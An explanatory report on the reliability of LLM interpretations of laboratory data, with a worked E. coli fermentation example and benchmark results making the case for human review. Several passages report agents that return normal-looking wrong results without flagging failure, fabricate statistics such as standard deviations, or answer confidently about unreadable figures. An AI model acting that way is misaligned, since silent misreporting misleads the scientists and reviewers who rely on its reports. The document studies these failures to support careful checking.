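# Reliability of Language Model Interpretations of Laboratory Data and the Case for Human Review

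## How a language model turns laboratory data into a written interpretation

Laboratories now use large language models (LLMs) to analyse experimental results and write reports on what they mean. An LLM is a program that produces text or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, and often on images. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products of this kind. Many laboratories run the model as an agent, which works in steps and can use tools to run code, search papers or send instructions to instruments. The agent uses each result in its next step.

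An interpretation is a statement about what data mean, while a value is measured or calculated. For example, a freezer log entry of −60 °C is a value, and "the compressor is failing" is an interpretation of it. A generated report is an account that an LLM drafts of an experiment's results and their meaning, and it usually mixes values and interpretations in the same paragraph.

Language models are attractive mainly because automated instruments produce more records than people care to read. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), an account of a hackathon on LLMs in materials science and chemistry, describes an agent that summarises the logs of automated electron microscope sessions, because finding one action in such a log by hand is tedious. LLMs could also reduce delays in autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the experiments, robots run them and software analyses the results. One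 failed analysis can hold up this cycle until an expert looks at it. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) proposes that an LLM handle such failures immediately and an expert review them later. Generated reports also keep the same headings and order regardless of who ran the experiment, which makes them easier to compare.

Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* on a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented.

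### From the instrument to the report

An invented but ordinary experiment illustrates the stages. A laboratory wants to know whether an enzyme works faster in a new buffer, a solution that keeps acidity steady. The enzyme splits a colourless compound and releases p-nitrophenol, which makes the liquid more yellow as the reaction proceeds. A technician fills three wells of a plastic plate with enzyme in the old buffer, at pH 7.0, and three with enzyme in the new buffer, at pH 7.5. The three wells for each buffer are replicates, repeats of one condition that show how much results vary by chance. A plate reader shines light through every well once a minute for ten minutes and records the absorbance, a measure of how much light the liquid blocks.

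The plate reader's software then exports a file with one column per well and one row per minute. The file omits much of what happened to the plate. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) points out that conventional automation logs only whether a script finished and discards details of how the robot handled each well, such as which pipette tip it reused or how long it waited. Differences in handling can then look like biological effects.

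Next, a person or a script cleans the data by dropping wells with air bubbles and subtracting the blank, which is the absorbance of a well without enzyme. Cleaning depends on noticing that something is wrong, which agents do inconsistently. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, an agent identified corrupted input files in seven of ten tasks and wrongly used decoy files in two of ten.

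The model must next interpret the units and sample labels. The file lists wells B4 to B6, and only a separate plate map links them to the new buffer. If the model swaps the two buffers, every later calculation uses the wrong samples, even if the arithmetic is correct. The failures listed in *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of study-sized tasks in computational biology, include confused sample identities, omitted samples, wrong units, and dummy values in place of results from the real data. Stronger models make fewer of the simplest mistakes. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a synthetic biobank in which agents can order experiments, agents misread the format of the returned results in 16 of the 143 runs that received any. Small models accounted for most of these failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 misread the format in 9 of 18 runs, compared with none of 39 for Claude Opus 5.

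The remaining steps are calculating the result (in this example, the rise in absorbance per minute, averaged over the replicates), plotting, writing the interpretation, and deciding whether to change the buffer. An LLM may do only the writing, or every step from data cleaning onwards.

Agents seem to be better at taking measurements than at interpreting them. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 37 condensed-matter physics tasks on virtual instruments, most of which replayed real recordings. The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. The long session caused part of the difficulty with analysis. When the researchers skipped the measurement and gave the agents clean data files, analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, and the best two configurations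 reached about 80%. The agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, and an LLM did the grading, so the gap between measurement and analysis is more informative than the exact scores.

### Numbers, pictures and code

Data can reach a model as numbers in the prompt, as an image of a plot, or through code that the model writes and runs on the data file. The typical error differs in each case.

A user can paste a table into the prompt and ask a question about it. The model then writes its answer piece by piece as text, without a calculator. Copying one value from a short table is easy, but adding up a column is harder. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on answering questions about tables, describes a model that retrieved the right 14 numbers but gave their sum as 48,154. The correct sum was about 51,596, so the answer looked normal but was about 7% too low.

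In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) traced such errors by having models add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits. Without using code, every model became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers' digits or carrying a one wrongly. The misalignment probably comes from the way models split numbers into chunks. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. The experiment explains these errors better than it predicts how often they will occur in laboratory work, because the models date from 2025 and laboratory values rarely reach twenty digits.

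A model that doesn't run code may also report a number that nobody calculated, such as a plausible standard deviation of "± 0.02" in the enzyme experiment. This is a hallucination, meaning content that the model presents as fact but that its data or sources do not support. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with code-based answers on the same 100 time-series tasks. The code-based answers were better at every level of difficulty, and without code even leading models often fabricated numbers or statistics.

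When a language model is given an image of a plot, it has to estimate values from the positions of points and bars. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,119 questions about figures from biology preprints. The best model came within 5% of the true value in 87.5% of cases, and within 2% in 73.8%. Logarithmic axes caused many of the errors, because a small error in position there produces a large error in the value. The models' tendency to report the nearest tick mark also caused many. For example, when a bar ended at 4.99 on an axis with labels up to 4, eight of the sixteen models answered 4.

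In the same experiment, an agent answered 90.0% of a set of questions correctly when it had the figures and 97.4% when it had the source tables instead. A laboratory that has the original file can therefore avoid much of this problem by sending the file rather than a picture of it.

A model may also give an answer when part of a plot is unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in scientific figures beyond recovery, then asked models about them. GPT-5.2 still supplied an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the uncertainty in 71%. The two performed almost equally well on clear figures, so a test using only those would not have revealed the difference.

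Letting the model run code prevents most arithmetic errors. In the addition test, Bie and colleagues found that a Gemini model with code execution stayed far more accurate on long numbers, and that its few errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its result. But the model still has to choose what to compute, and a script can use the wrong column, drop half the samples or define a rate incorrectly without producing an error message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 failed runs of one data-analysis agent and found that 405 of them (70%) had delivered normal-looking wrong results without reporting a failure. Those 405 runs made up 38% of all 1,054 tasks, which were general data analysis, not laboratory work.

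In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked agents to convert eight published sets of mouse brain recordings into a common format. All 48 runs in the main test produced a file in the right format, but only 11 passed every outcome check. Many mistakes looked reasonable, such as an unsuitable time resolution or a wrong rule for excluding trials, and they often changed from one run to the next. Newer models with a better prompt scored higher, averaging 91% for the best combination, but still made errors.

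Some laboratories may prefer to keep a fixed, validated script and use the LLM only to supervise it. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, the model can accept the script's result, adjust a few preset parameters, or return no value, which limits its opportunities to make strange choices. The study did not establish whether the model can detect when a calculation finishes normally but its result makes no physical sense.

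### Context missing from the file

Even a perfect script works only on what is in the file. Suppose the technician recalibrated the pH probe between mixing the old buffer and the new one, so that the two pH values are not on the same scale. Or suppose the wells with old buffer stood on the bench for five minutes before the reader started, so that the first readings missed the fastest part of the reaction. Or suppose the technician opened a new lot of the colourless compound halfway through. Any of these could create or distort a difference between the buffers, and the absorbance file would not show the cause. A colleague who was in the room may remember it, but an LLM has only what someone put into the prompt or the files.

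Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, call such factors "hidden variables". Their example is seasonal change in laboratory conditions, which chemists typically do not control for and mention only in private, if at all. They also include tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that experienced people have but cannot easily put into words.

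Agents tend to fill these gaps with assumptions. In early tests, Zhang and Branson found that agents often guessed what a data field meant from its name and skipped basic consistency checks, such as comparing the number of trials in the data with the number reported in the paper. A column headed "T2" could hold a second temperature or a second time point, and the script will run even if the agent guesses wrong.

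Direct measurements of how missing context affects interpretations of laboratory data are hard to find. The closest controlled test concerns official statistics. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 questions about European data, three times each, with and without a card that explained the dataset's codes and units. The card raised fully correct answers from 27.8% to 51.1%. Among programs that ran and gave well-formed output, the share with a wrong answer fell from 64.8% to 33.3%. Extra attempts also helped, but including error messages gave no further improvement, because those messages describe problems in the code and most mistakes came from misunderstanding what the numbers meant.

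A plate map and a good notebook page should help an LLM in much the same way as the statistical codes. But the codes were already written down, whereas nobody may have recorded that a plate stood on the bench for five minutes.

### Five kinds of statement

The sentences in a generated report fall into five kinds, and each needs a different check. In a report on the enzyme experiment, they might read as follows.

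| Kind | Example sentence | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | "After ten minutes the absorbance in well B4 was 0.53." | The instrument's file |
| Calculated value | "In the new buffer, absorbance rose by 0.048 per minute on average." | The file, the blank and the formula |
| Comparison | "The yellow colour developed 60% faster in the new buffer than in the old one." | Both calculated values, the spread of the replicates, and evidence that both sets of wells had the same treatment |
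| Explanation | "The new buffer makes the enzyme more active." | Rival explanations, and often a further experiment |
| Recommendation | "The laboratory should use the new buffer from now on." | A sound explanation, plus costs and aims that are not in the data |

A reader can check a measured value against the record in seconds, and anyone with the file can repeat a calculation. Checking a comparison takes some judgement about whether the difference could be due to chance and whether the groups were treated equally, but most of it can still be checked from the numbers.

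The explanation is harder because more than one can fit. p-Nitrophenol is strongly yellow only after it has lost a proton, and the share of molecules in that state depends on the pH:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH))

The pKa of p-nitrophenol, the pH at which half the molecules have lost the proton, is about 7.15. The share that has lost it is 41% at pH 7.0 and 69% at pH 7.5, so the same amount of product looks about 67% yellower in the new buffer. That is enough to account for the whole 60% difference even if the enzyme works no faster than before. A reviewer could check the first three sentences in the table against the file, find no mistake, and still approve a wrong explanation. Rereading the data would not help. The recommendation depends on the result of a repeat test in which the technician adds strong alkali to every well before reading it, to stop the reaction and turn all the p-nitrophenol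 yellow.

An LLM writes "the absorbance was 0.53" and "the new buffer makes the enzyme more active" in the same tone, so the wording doesn't show that the file supports only the statement about absorbance.

Whole analyses are also hard to judge by their appearance. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 image-analysis tasks from published biological studies, using the studies' results as the answer key. An AI judge graded each run on its choice of method, quality control and documentation. Neither these grades nor the time an agent spent distinguished correct runs from wrong ones. Scores also varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents, so one good report is only weak evidence that the same agent's next report will be good.

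## A fermentation time course read correctly and incorrectly

A fermentation is the growth of microbes in a stirred vessel, called a fermenter or bioreactor, usually to make a product such as an enzyme or a drug. Laboratories follow it with a time course, a series of measurements of the same culture over hours or days. These measurements depend on one another because cells consume sugar and oxygen as they grow, so a reviewer can check many statements about one column of the table against the others.

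The fermentation in this example is hypothetical, and no language model wrote the report sentences, but the biology comes from published experiments. The example shows how plausible errors arise and how a reviewer could find them, but it isn't evidence of how often LLMs make them.

A laboratory grows the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) in batch, meaning all the sugar is in the vessel at the start. The liquid growth medium initially contains 10 g/L of glucose and no other significant carbon source. Stirring speed and air flow stay constant, and a controller holds the pH at 7.0. A technician takes a sample every two hours.

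| Time (h) | Biomass (g/L) | Glucose (g/L) | Acetate (g/L) | Dissolved oxygen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 9.6 | 0 | 96 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 74 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 85 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 98 |

The table gives the oxygen reading only at each sampling time, but the probe measures continuously. Its log, in a separate file, shows a minimum near 40% at 7.7 h.

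### What the four columns measure

Biomass is the dry mass of cells in a litre of culture. To measure it directly, a technician separates the cells from a known volume, dries them and weighs them. This is slow. Marisch, Bayer and colleagues (2013), for example, in *A Comparative Analysis of Industrial Escherichia coli K–12 and B Strains*, dried their samples for 24 hours. Laboratories therefore often measure optical density (OD) instead, which is how strongly the culture blocks light, and multiply it by a conversion factor. In the example, the laboratory's own calibration gives 0.40 g/L per OD unit, so 4.6 g/L at 8 h corresponds to an OD of 11.5.

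Dense samples need diluting before they go into the photometer. The photometer used in *Repetitive Fed-Batch* (Kopp, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) was linear only between ODs of 0.2 and 0.8. A sample with an OD of 11.5 would need roughly a twentyfold dilution, and someone would then have to multiply the reading by the dilution factor.

To measure glucose and acetate, the technician removes the cells and runs the remaining liquid through a chromatography column, which separates the compounds. A detector measures each one, and software calculates its concentration by comparing the signal with those from standards of known concentration. A "0" in the table means only that the instrument detected nothing. Very small values may also be inaccurate. Kopp and colleagues calibrated with standards from 1 to 50 g/L, so a reading of 0.1 g/L would have been far below their weakest standard.

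*E. coli* releases acetate, the salt of acetic acid, as a by-product when it grows quickly on glucose, and consumes it once the glucose is gone. Enjalbert, Letisse and Portais (2013), in *Physiological and Molecular Timing of the Glucose to Acetate Transition*, followed this change in three cultures. Acetate peaked when the glucose ran out, and the cells then used it up in three hours. Cells continue to grow on acetate, but more slowly. *Enhanced production of heterologous proteins by a synthetic microbial community* reproduces this slower growth in a simulation, and the rise from 4.6 to 4.9 g/L at the end of the example fits it.

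Dissolved oxygen is expressed as a percentage of the amount the liquid holds when saturated with air. Cells consume oxygen, and bubbles of air replace it. As the culture grows, the level falls until oxygen enters as fast as the cells consume it.

### Growth rate and yield

While nutrients are plentiful, a culture grows in proportion to its size. If X₁ is the biomass at time t₁ and X₂ the biomass at t₂, then X₂ = X₁ · e^(μ(t₂ − t₁)), where μ is the specific growth rate. Solving for μ gives

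μ = ln(X₂/X₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

From 0 to 2 h, the growth rate is ln(0.27/0.10)/2, or 0.50 per hour. It is also 0.50 over the next two intervals, so the culture doubles about every 1.4 hours. Real data would scatter more. From 6 to 8 h, the rate falls to ln(4.6/2.0)/2, or 0.42 per hour.

The arithmetic behind 0.42 is correct, but the culture probably never grew steadily at that rate. The formula assumes constant growth throughout the interval, which is why *Production of medium-chain-length polyhydroxyalkanoates by sequential feeding of xylose and octanoic acid* applies it only to the exponential phase. If a culture had 2.0 g/L at 6 h and kept growing at 0.50 per hour, it would reach 4.6 g/L after ln(2.3)/0.50 = 1.67 hours, at about 7.7 h. Growing at that rate until 8 h would have brought it to 5.4 g/L and required about 7.6 g/L of glucose, but only 5.8 g/L was left.

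The 0.42 is therefore an average over 100 minutes of growth at the full rate and 20 minutes of almost no growth. Growth stops abruptly because a large culture consumes glucose quickly. By the same calculation, 2.9 g/L of glucose remained at 7 h, and the cells consumed all of it in the next 40 minutes.

The yield is the biomass formed per gram of glucose consumed. By 8 h the culture had formed 4.6 − 0.10 = 4.5 g/L of cells from 10.0 g/L of glucose, so the yield was 0.45 g/g. Using the last sample, at 10 h, gives (4.9 − 0.10)/10.0 = 0.48 g/g, which includes 0.3 g/L of cells that grew on acetate after the glucose ran out. This figure is valid for the whole run, since the acetate also came from the glucose, but it is too high for the yield during growth on glucose. A report that used the 8 h sample for one run and the 10 h sample for another would show an improvement of about 7% between two identical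 cultures.

### "Acetate inhibited growth from 6 h"

A report could use this sentence to explain the fall in growth rate from 0.50 to 0.42 per hour. The explanation fits the growth and acetate columns, because acetate rises from 0.4 to 1.0 g/L over the same interval. It also fits many published papers. In *Acetate is a beneficial nutrient for E. coli at low glycolytic flux*, Millard, Gosselin‐Monplaisir and colleagues (2023) describe acetate toxicity as the established view and cite about a dozen papers for it.

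The glucose had run out by 8 h, which suggests a simpler explanation. The oxygen readings can help distinguish between the two explanations. With constant stirring and air flow, the drop below 100% is roughly proportional to the culture's oxygen consumption. At 6 h, 2.0 g/L of growing cells had lowered the level by 26 percentage points, or 13 points per g/L. At 8 h there were 4.6 g/L of cells. If they had still been growing at 0.50 per hour, they would have lowered the level by 60 points, to 40%. If acetate had slowed their growth to 0.42 per hour and their oxygen use had fallen in proportion, the level would have been about 50%. The table shows 85%, so most of the oxygen consumption had already stopped.

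In the probe log, the oxygen minimum came at 7.7 h, as expected if the cells grew steadily and then stopped. If they had grown at 0.42 per hour for the whole interval, the glucose would have lasted until 8.0 h and the minimum would have come then.

Fermentation laboratories routinely rely on this signal. Enjalbert and colleagues defined the moment glucose ran out, to within 30 seconds, as the point when oxygen suddenly rose. Kopp and colleagues recognised that the sugar had run out by an oxygen peak or a drop in carbon dioxide.

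The concentration of acetate also matters. Pinhal, Ropers and colleagues (2019), in *Acetate Metabolism and the Inhibition of Bacterial Growth by Acetate*, found that adding 128 mmol/L of acetate (about 7.6 g/L) to *E. coli* growing on glucose at pH 7.4 reduced the growth rate from 0.75 to 0.40 per hour. Interpolating along an exponential curve like the one they fitted suggests a reduction of roughly 5% at 0.4 g/L and 11% at 1.0 g/L, compared with the apparent fall of 17% in the example. The effect is much stronger at lower pH. At pH 6.4 the same concentration cut the growth rate from 0.74 to 0.08 per hour, so the reduction at pH 7.0 could be larger than the interpolation suggests. Some mild inhibition is therefore possible, but the numbers in the example can be explained without it.

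The same sentence might be right in another run. Marisch and colleagues gave their cultures 40 g/L of glucose, and two of their three strains accumulated between 4.7 and 6.3 g/L of acetate. *Application of Acetate as a Substrate for the Production of Value-Added Chemicals*, a review, reports that growth suffers severely at about 5 g/L. Acetate can also help growth. When Millard and colleagues used a chemical to restrict the cells' uptake of glucose, 30 mmol/L of acetate made growth less sensitive to the restriction, because the cells used the acetate as food.

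A laboratory needs a control to establish inhibition. Pinhal and colleagues split each starting culture in two, then added acetate solution to one half and the same volume of acetate-free solution to the other. They calculated growth rates only from samples with an OD below 1, because denser cultures have less oxygen and a more acidic medium, either of which could be mistaken for an effect of the added acetate. The example has no such control. Its data do support the conclusion that growth on glucose stopped at about 7.7 h, when the glucose ran out.

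### "Dissolved oxygen never fell below 74%"

A model that reports that dissolved oxygen "never" fell below 74% has copied the lowest value in the table correctly, but the claim is false. The samples were taken at only six moments, and oxygen fell to a minimum of about 40% between two of them. It would be true to say that dissolved oxygen was at least 74% in all six samples.

The error could lead to a bad decision. Suppose the laboratory wants more cells and considers doubling the glucose to 20 g/L, which would support about 9.1 g/L of biomass. If 4.6 g/L of biomass had lowered the oxygen by only 26 points, there would be ample oxygen for this. At the actual 13 points per g/L, the oxygen would reach zero at about 7.7 g/L of biomass. *Escherichia coli BL21 adapts its central carbon metabolism to recombinant protein production* (Rane, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reports that when *E. coli*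 lacks oxygen, it switches rapidly to fermentative pathways and accumulates acids at the expense of biomass or product.

A careful reader could have suspected the gap from the table alone. Biomass more than doubled between 6 and 8 h, yet oxygen was higher at the end of the interval than at the beginning, so it must have fallen and then risen in between. Multiplying 13 points per g/L by 4.6 g/L gives a drop of about 60 points, which predicts the missing minimum of 40%. This estimate works only because stirring and air flow were constant. Marisch and colleagues instead held oxygen at 30% by adjusting the stirrer and the air supply. In such a run, the oxygen trace stays flat while demand rises, and the stirrer and air-flow records show the increase.

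Sampling gaps also mislead people. *A Desmethylphosphinothricin Dipeptide Derivative Effectively Inhibits Escherichia coli and Bacillus subtilis Growth* describes a culture that grew, declined and then grew again. The researchers missed the peak at hour 10 because they monitored growth only from hour 13 to hour 20. They found it after switching to an instrument that incubated and measured the plate continuously.

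How often to sample depends on how fast the culture changes. Enjalbert and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to learn when the glucose would run out, then sampled every 10 minutes around that time and every 30 minutes otherwise. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) points out that industrial laboratories often have far fewer samples because each one needs skilled manual work. In the industrial cell cultures described in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (Khuat, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an optical instrument took a spectrum every 45 to 55 minutes, but staff measured nutrients and waste products only twice a day. The researchers had to pair each manual measurement with a spectrum taken at a slightly different time. An LLM that merges two such files must also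 decide how to pair them, and a report should state which rule it used.

A continuous log also has errors. *Optical Fiber pH and Dissolved Oxygen Sensors for Bioreactor Monitoring* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists drift, deposits on the sensor, clinging gas bubbles and sensitivity to temperature and pressure among the weaknesses of conventional probes. Drift is a slow change in the reading while the true value stays the same. A few percentage points of drift over ten hours would make the difference between 98% and 100% meaningless, so a report shouldn't use it as evidence that the cells were still respiring at the end. But drift could hardly cause a rise from 40% to 85% in 20 minutes.

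A bubble on the oxygen probe could cause a sudden jump, and the best safeguard against misreading it is an independent signal. *Influence of Varying Pre-Culture Conditions on the Level of Population Heterogeneity* (Hoang, Riessner and colleagues, 2023) reports ten *E. coli* runs in which oxygen rose steeply and carbon dioxide in the exhaust gas fell at the same stage, after the glucose ran out. The two signals need not line up exactly, because the probe responds slowly and the exhaust gas takes time to pass through the vessel's headspace and tubing. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* corrects for both delays.

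Drift in the pH probe would be harder to notice, because the controller keeps the displayed value at 7.0 whatever the true value is. Acidity strongly affects acetate inhibition, so a reviewer of any claim about acetate should ask when the probe was last calibrated.

### "The new medium raised biomass by 8%"

Suppose the laboratory also makes one run with a new medium containing the same amount of glucose, and finds 5.3 g/L of biomass at 10 h, compared with 4.9 g/L in the original medium. If a language model writes that the new medium "raised" biomass by 8%, the percentage is correct, but the word attributes the difference to the medium. With only one run in each medium, the difference could be variation between runs.

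Earlier runs in the old medium show how much the result varies by chance. In the example, their coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 6%. For a mean of 4.9 g/L, this is a standard deviation of about 0.29 g/L. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.42 g/L. If the media were equally good and the variation were roughly normally distributed, a difference at least as large as the observed 0.4 g/L, in either direction, would occur about one time in three.

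A CV of 6% is realistic. Marisch and colleagues ran each of their strains three times under the same conditions. HMS174 ended at 13.3, 14.4 and 13.4 g/L, a CV of about 4%, and RV308 ended at 15.2, 14.9 and 17.5 g/L, a CV of about 9%. A laboratory comparing only the last two RV308 runs would have seen a difference of about 17% with no change of medium.

The three final values for the third strain, BL21, are 17.7, 15.6 and 17.9 g/L. A footnote explains that the technician took the 15.6 g/L sample before the end of the run. Software that reads the numbers without the footnote would mistake this early sample for a poor result.

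More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't remove a systematic difference between the groups. In the example, the new-medium run also started from a different inoculum (the living cells used to start a culture), with 0.20 g/L of cells instead of 0.10. The extra 0.10 g/L equals a quarter of the final difference. The larger inoculum would also exhaust the glucose more than an hour earlier, leaving the cells longer to grow on acetate before the 10 h sample. The comparison is confounded because the medium and the inoculum could each have contributed to the difference.

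Sampling time can make the confusion much worse. At the same growth rate of 0.50 per hour, a culture that starts at 0.20 g/L reaches 4.0 g/L at 6 h, while one that starts at 0.10 g/L reaches 2.0 g/L. A report based on the 6 h samples could claim that the new medium doubled the biomass, even if the medium had no effect.

The history of the inoculum matters as well as its size. Hoang and colleagues varied the medium, harvest time and transferred volume of the pre-culture, the small culture that supplies the inoculum. The lag before visible growth averaged 5.5 hours with a standard deviation of 1.3 hours, while the maximum growth rate hardly changed, at 0.729 ± 0.009 per hour. Final biomass was 11.19 ± 1.35 g/L, a CV of 12%. Cultures that grow equally fast can therefore look very different at a fixed clock time if their lags differ.

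For a fair test, a laboratory would divide one pre-culture between the two media, inoculate every vessel with the same amount and compare the cultures at the same stage, such as when glucose runs out. With a CV of 6%, it would need about ten replicate runs on each medium to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8%. Few laboratories would run twenty fermentations to answer that question, so the conclusion may be only that the new medium reached 5.3 g/L in one run and that its effect is unknown.

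An LLM can calculate the chance variation if it has the earlier runs, and the table's first row would show 0.20 instead of 0.10 g/L. The source and age of the pre-culture are usually recorded in a notebook.

### Optical density mistaken for grams per litre

The last error is in the units. A file has a column headed "biomass" that actually contains OD, and the report includes the sentence "Biomass reached 11.5 g/L at 8 h." Hoang and colleagues' cultures ended at about the same concentration, but they started with 20 g/L of glucose, twice as much as in the example. Checking only whether 11.5 g/L is a normal value for *E. coli* would therefore miss the error.

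The growth rate would not reveal the mistake either. Every value in the column is 2.5 times too high, and the formula uses only the ratio of two values, so the factor cancels out. Rane and colleagues calculate growth rates directly from OD for this reason. The mistake does change the yield. The OD rose from 0.25 to 11.5, so the yield appears to be 11.25/10.0, or 1.1 g/g.

A carbon balance, which compares the carbon supplied with the carbon in the products, shows that this is impossible. *Evaluation of three industrial Escherichia coli strains in fed-batch cultivations* states that in a completely defined system all the supplied carbon can be found in the products. Glucose is 40% carbon by mass, so 10 g/L supplies 4.0 g/L of carbon. The same paper uses the formula CH₁.₇₇O₀.₄₉N₀.₂₄ for *E. coli* biomass, which works out to 48% carbon. Acetate is about 40% carbon.

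The table below shows the balance at 8 h with the correct biomass. The last column gives the shares that Enjalbert and colleagues measured in their own cultures when the glucose ran out.

| Destination of the carbon | Example (g/L) | Example (share) | Enjalbert and colleagues (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New biomass | 4.5 × 0.48 = 2.16 | 54% | 54.8% |
| Acetate | 1.0 × 0.40 = 0.40 | 10% | 8.6% |
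| Carbon dioxide | 4.0 − 2.16 − 0.40 = 1.44 | 36%, by subtraction | 31.0%, measured |
| Other products | Not measured | – | 0.8% |
| Not accounted for | – | – | 4.7% |

The example is close to the real cultures. If OD is treated as grams per litre, the new biomass alone appears to contain 11.25 × 0.48 = 5.4 g/L of carbon, but the glucose supplied only 4.0 g/L. If glucose was the only important carbon source, nothing about the strain or the medium can explain that figure. Even if the cells released no carbon dioxide or acetate, the yield could not exceed 0.40/0.48, or 0.83 g/g. The calculation is simple enough for software to run on every report.

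The balance would also expose some other large errors. For example, 17 mmol/L of acetate is about 1.0 g/L, but a model that misread it as 17 g/L would calculate 6.8 g/L of carbon in acetate alone.

Smaller errors can pass the carbon balance. In the example, carbon dioxide is calculated as the carbon left over, so the balance closes at exactly 100% as long as the other products don't contain more carbon than was supplied. With 0.40 g/L of carbon in acetate, the remaining carbon is enough for 3.6/0.48 = 7.5 g/L of new biomass, which is 67% more than the true value. Errors that make the biomass too low always pass.

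A wrong conversion factor is a realistic error of this kind. *Less Genome, More Gain* reports 0.27 g/L per OD unit for two *E. coli* strains, while *Transcriptional profiling of the stringent response mutant strain E. coli SR* reports 0.324 for another. The relation can also change within one organism. In an alga described in *Improving accuracy of cell and chromophore concentration measurements using optical density*, it shifted twofold as the alga's colonies changed size. If an LLM used 0.27 from the literature instead of the laboratory's own 0.40, it would report about 3.1 g/L at 8 h rather than 4.6. Carbon dioxide would then account for 54% of the carbon in the balance, which is high but not impossible.

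Measuring the carbon dioxide makes the check much stricter. If the exhaust gas really contained 36% of the carbon, the wrong factor would leave the balance at about 82%. Real balances come closer to 100%; those of Hoang and colleagues closed between 96% and 106%. Not every laboratory measures carbon dioxide, and *Online monitored characterization of Phocaeicola vulgatus for organic acid production* leaves it out of its balance for that reason. A report of a closed carbon balance should therefore state whether carbon dioxide was measured or calculated as the remainder.

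Even a complete carbon balance would not reveal the other three errors. The acetate explanation uses the same concentrations as the correct one, so the carbon adds up either way. Dissolved oxygen is not part of the calculation, so the missed minimum does not affect the result. The carbon balances equally well in the runs with the old and new media, whatever caused the runs to differ.

*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) recommends that automated laboratories require a human check whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. That rule would not catch these errors either, because acetate at 1.0 g/L, oxygen at 74% and biomass at 5.3 g/L are all normal values. To correct the errors, a reviewer has to compare the columns, open the probe log and ask where the inoculum came from.

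## Tests on fermentation plots, assay data and a microscope

The most direct way to find out how often language models misinterpret fermentations would be to give them many complete time courses, ask for a report on each, and have experts mark every statement. This would need a collection of fermentation records with known explanations, and few suitable records are public. Hur, Jeon and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling*. A run takes days to weeks and is expensive, companies treat their process data as trade secrets, and research groups collect data for different purposes. Curated records of fed-batch cultures, in which the operator adds nutrients during the run, are especially rare, so the team worked only with batch cultures and assembled 11 datasets from seven kinds of bacteria.

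These datasets suited the team's purpose of training neural networks to predict growth curves, but they would make a poor test of interpretation. The networks predict only cell density or an equivalent such as OD, so a test built on those curves could not include the missed oxygen minimum or the claim about acetate. Hur and colleagues also removed every curve that a standard growth model fitted badly, but a laboratory most needs an explanation when a curve looks odd.

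Simulation could fill part of the gap. The same team generated artificial growth curves from equations, and larger simulators of industrial fermentation exist. A model's interpretation of simulated data is easy to grade because whoever runs the simulator knows the true cause of every rise and dip. However, simulated data won't include errors such as mislabelled columns or forgotten calibrations unless someone adds them.

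The evidence so far comes from related tasks: questions about plots, decisions based on drug-discovery data, experiments on a microscope, and the everyday work of a research organisation. None of these tests includes a complete fermentation time course.

### Ten questions about laboratory images

The test closest to fermentation has only ten questions. They are part of *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a set of 608 test items collected from 22 bioengineering research groups. Each is a multiple-choice question about an image, such as a bacterial growth curve, a fed-batch fermentation profile, an enzyme-kinetics plot or a photograph of cells. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the team put each question once to 16 models that accept images. The models could not use tools.

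Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 9B each answered eight of the ten questions correctly. Qwen 3.5 9B is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. These scores are unlikely to be luck, since each question had four options and a model that guessed would average 2.5 correct answers and get eight or more about once in 2,400 attempts.

But ten questions cannot measure accuracy precisely. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for a score of eight out of ten runs from about 49% to 94%, so a model with that score might misread anywhere from about one image in seventeen to about half of them. Ye and colleagues call the set a pilot and warn against using it to rank models.

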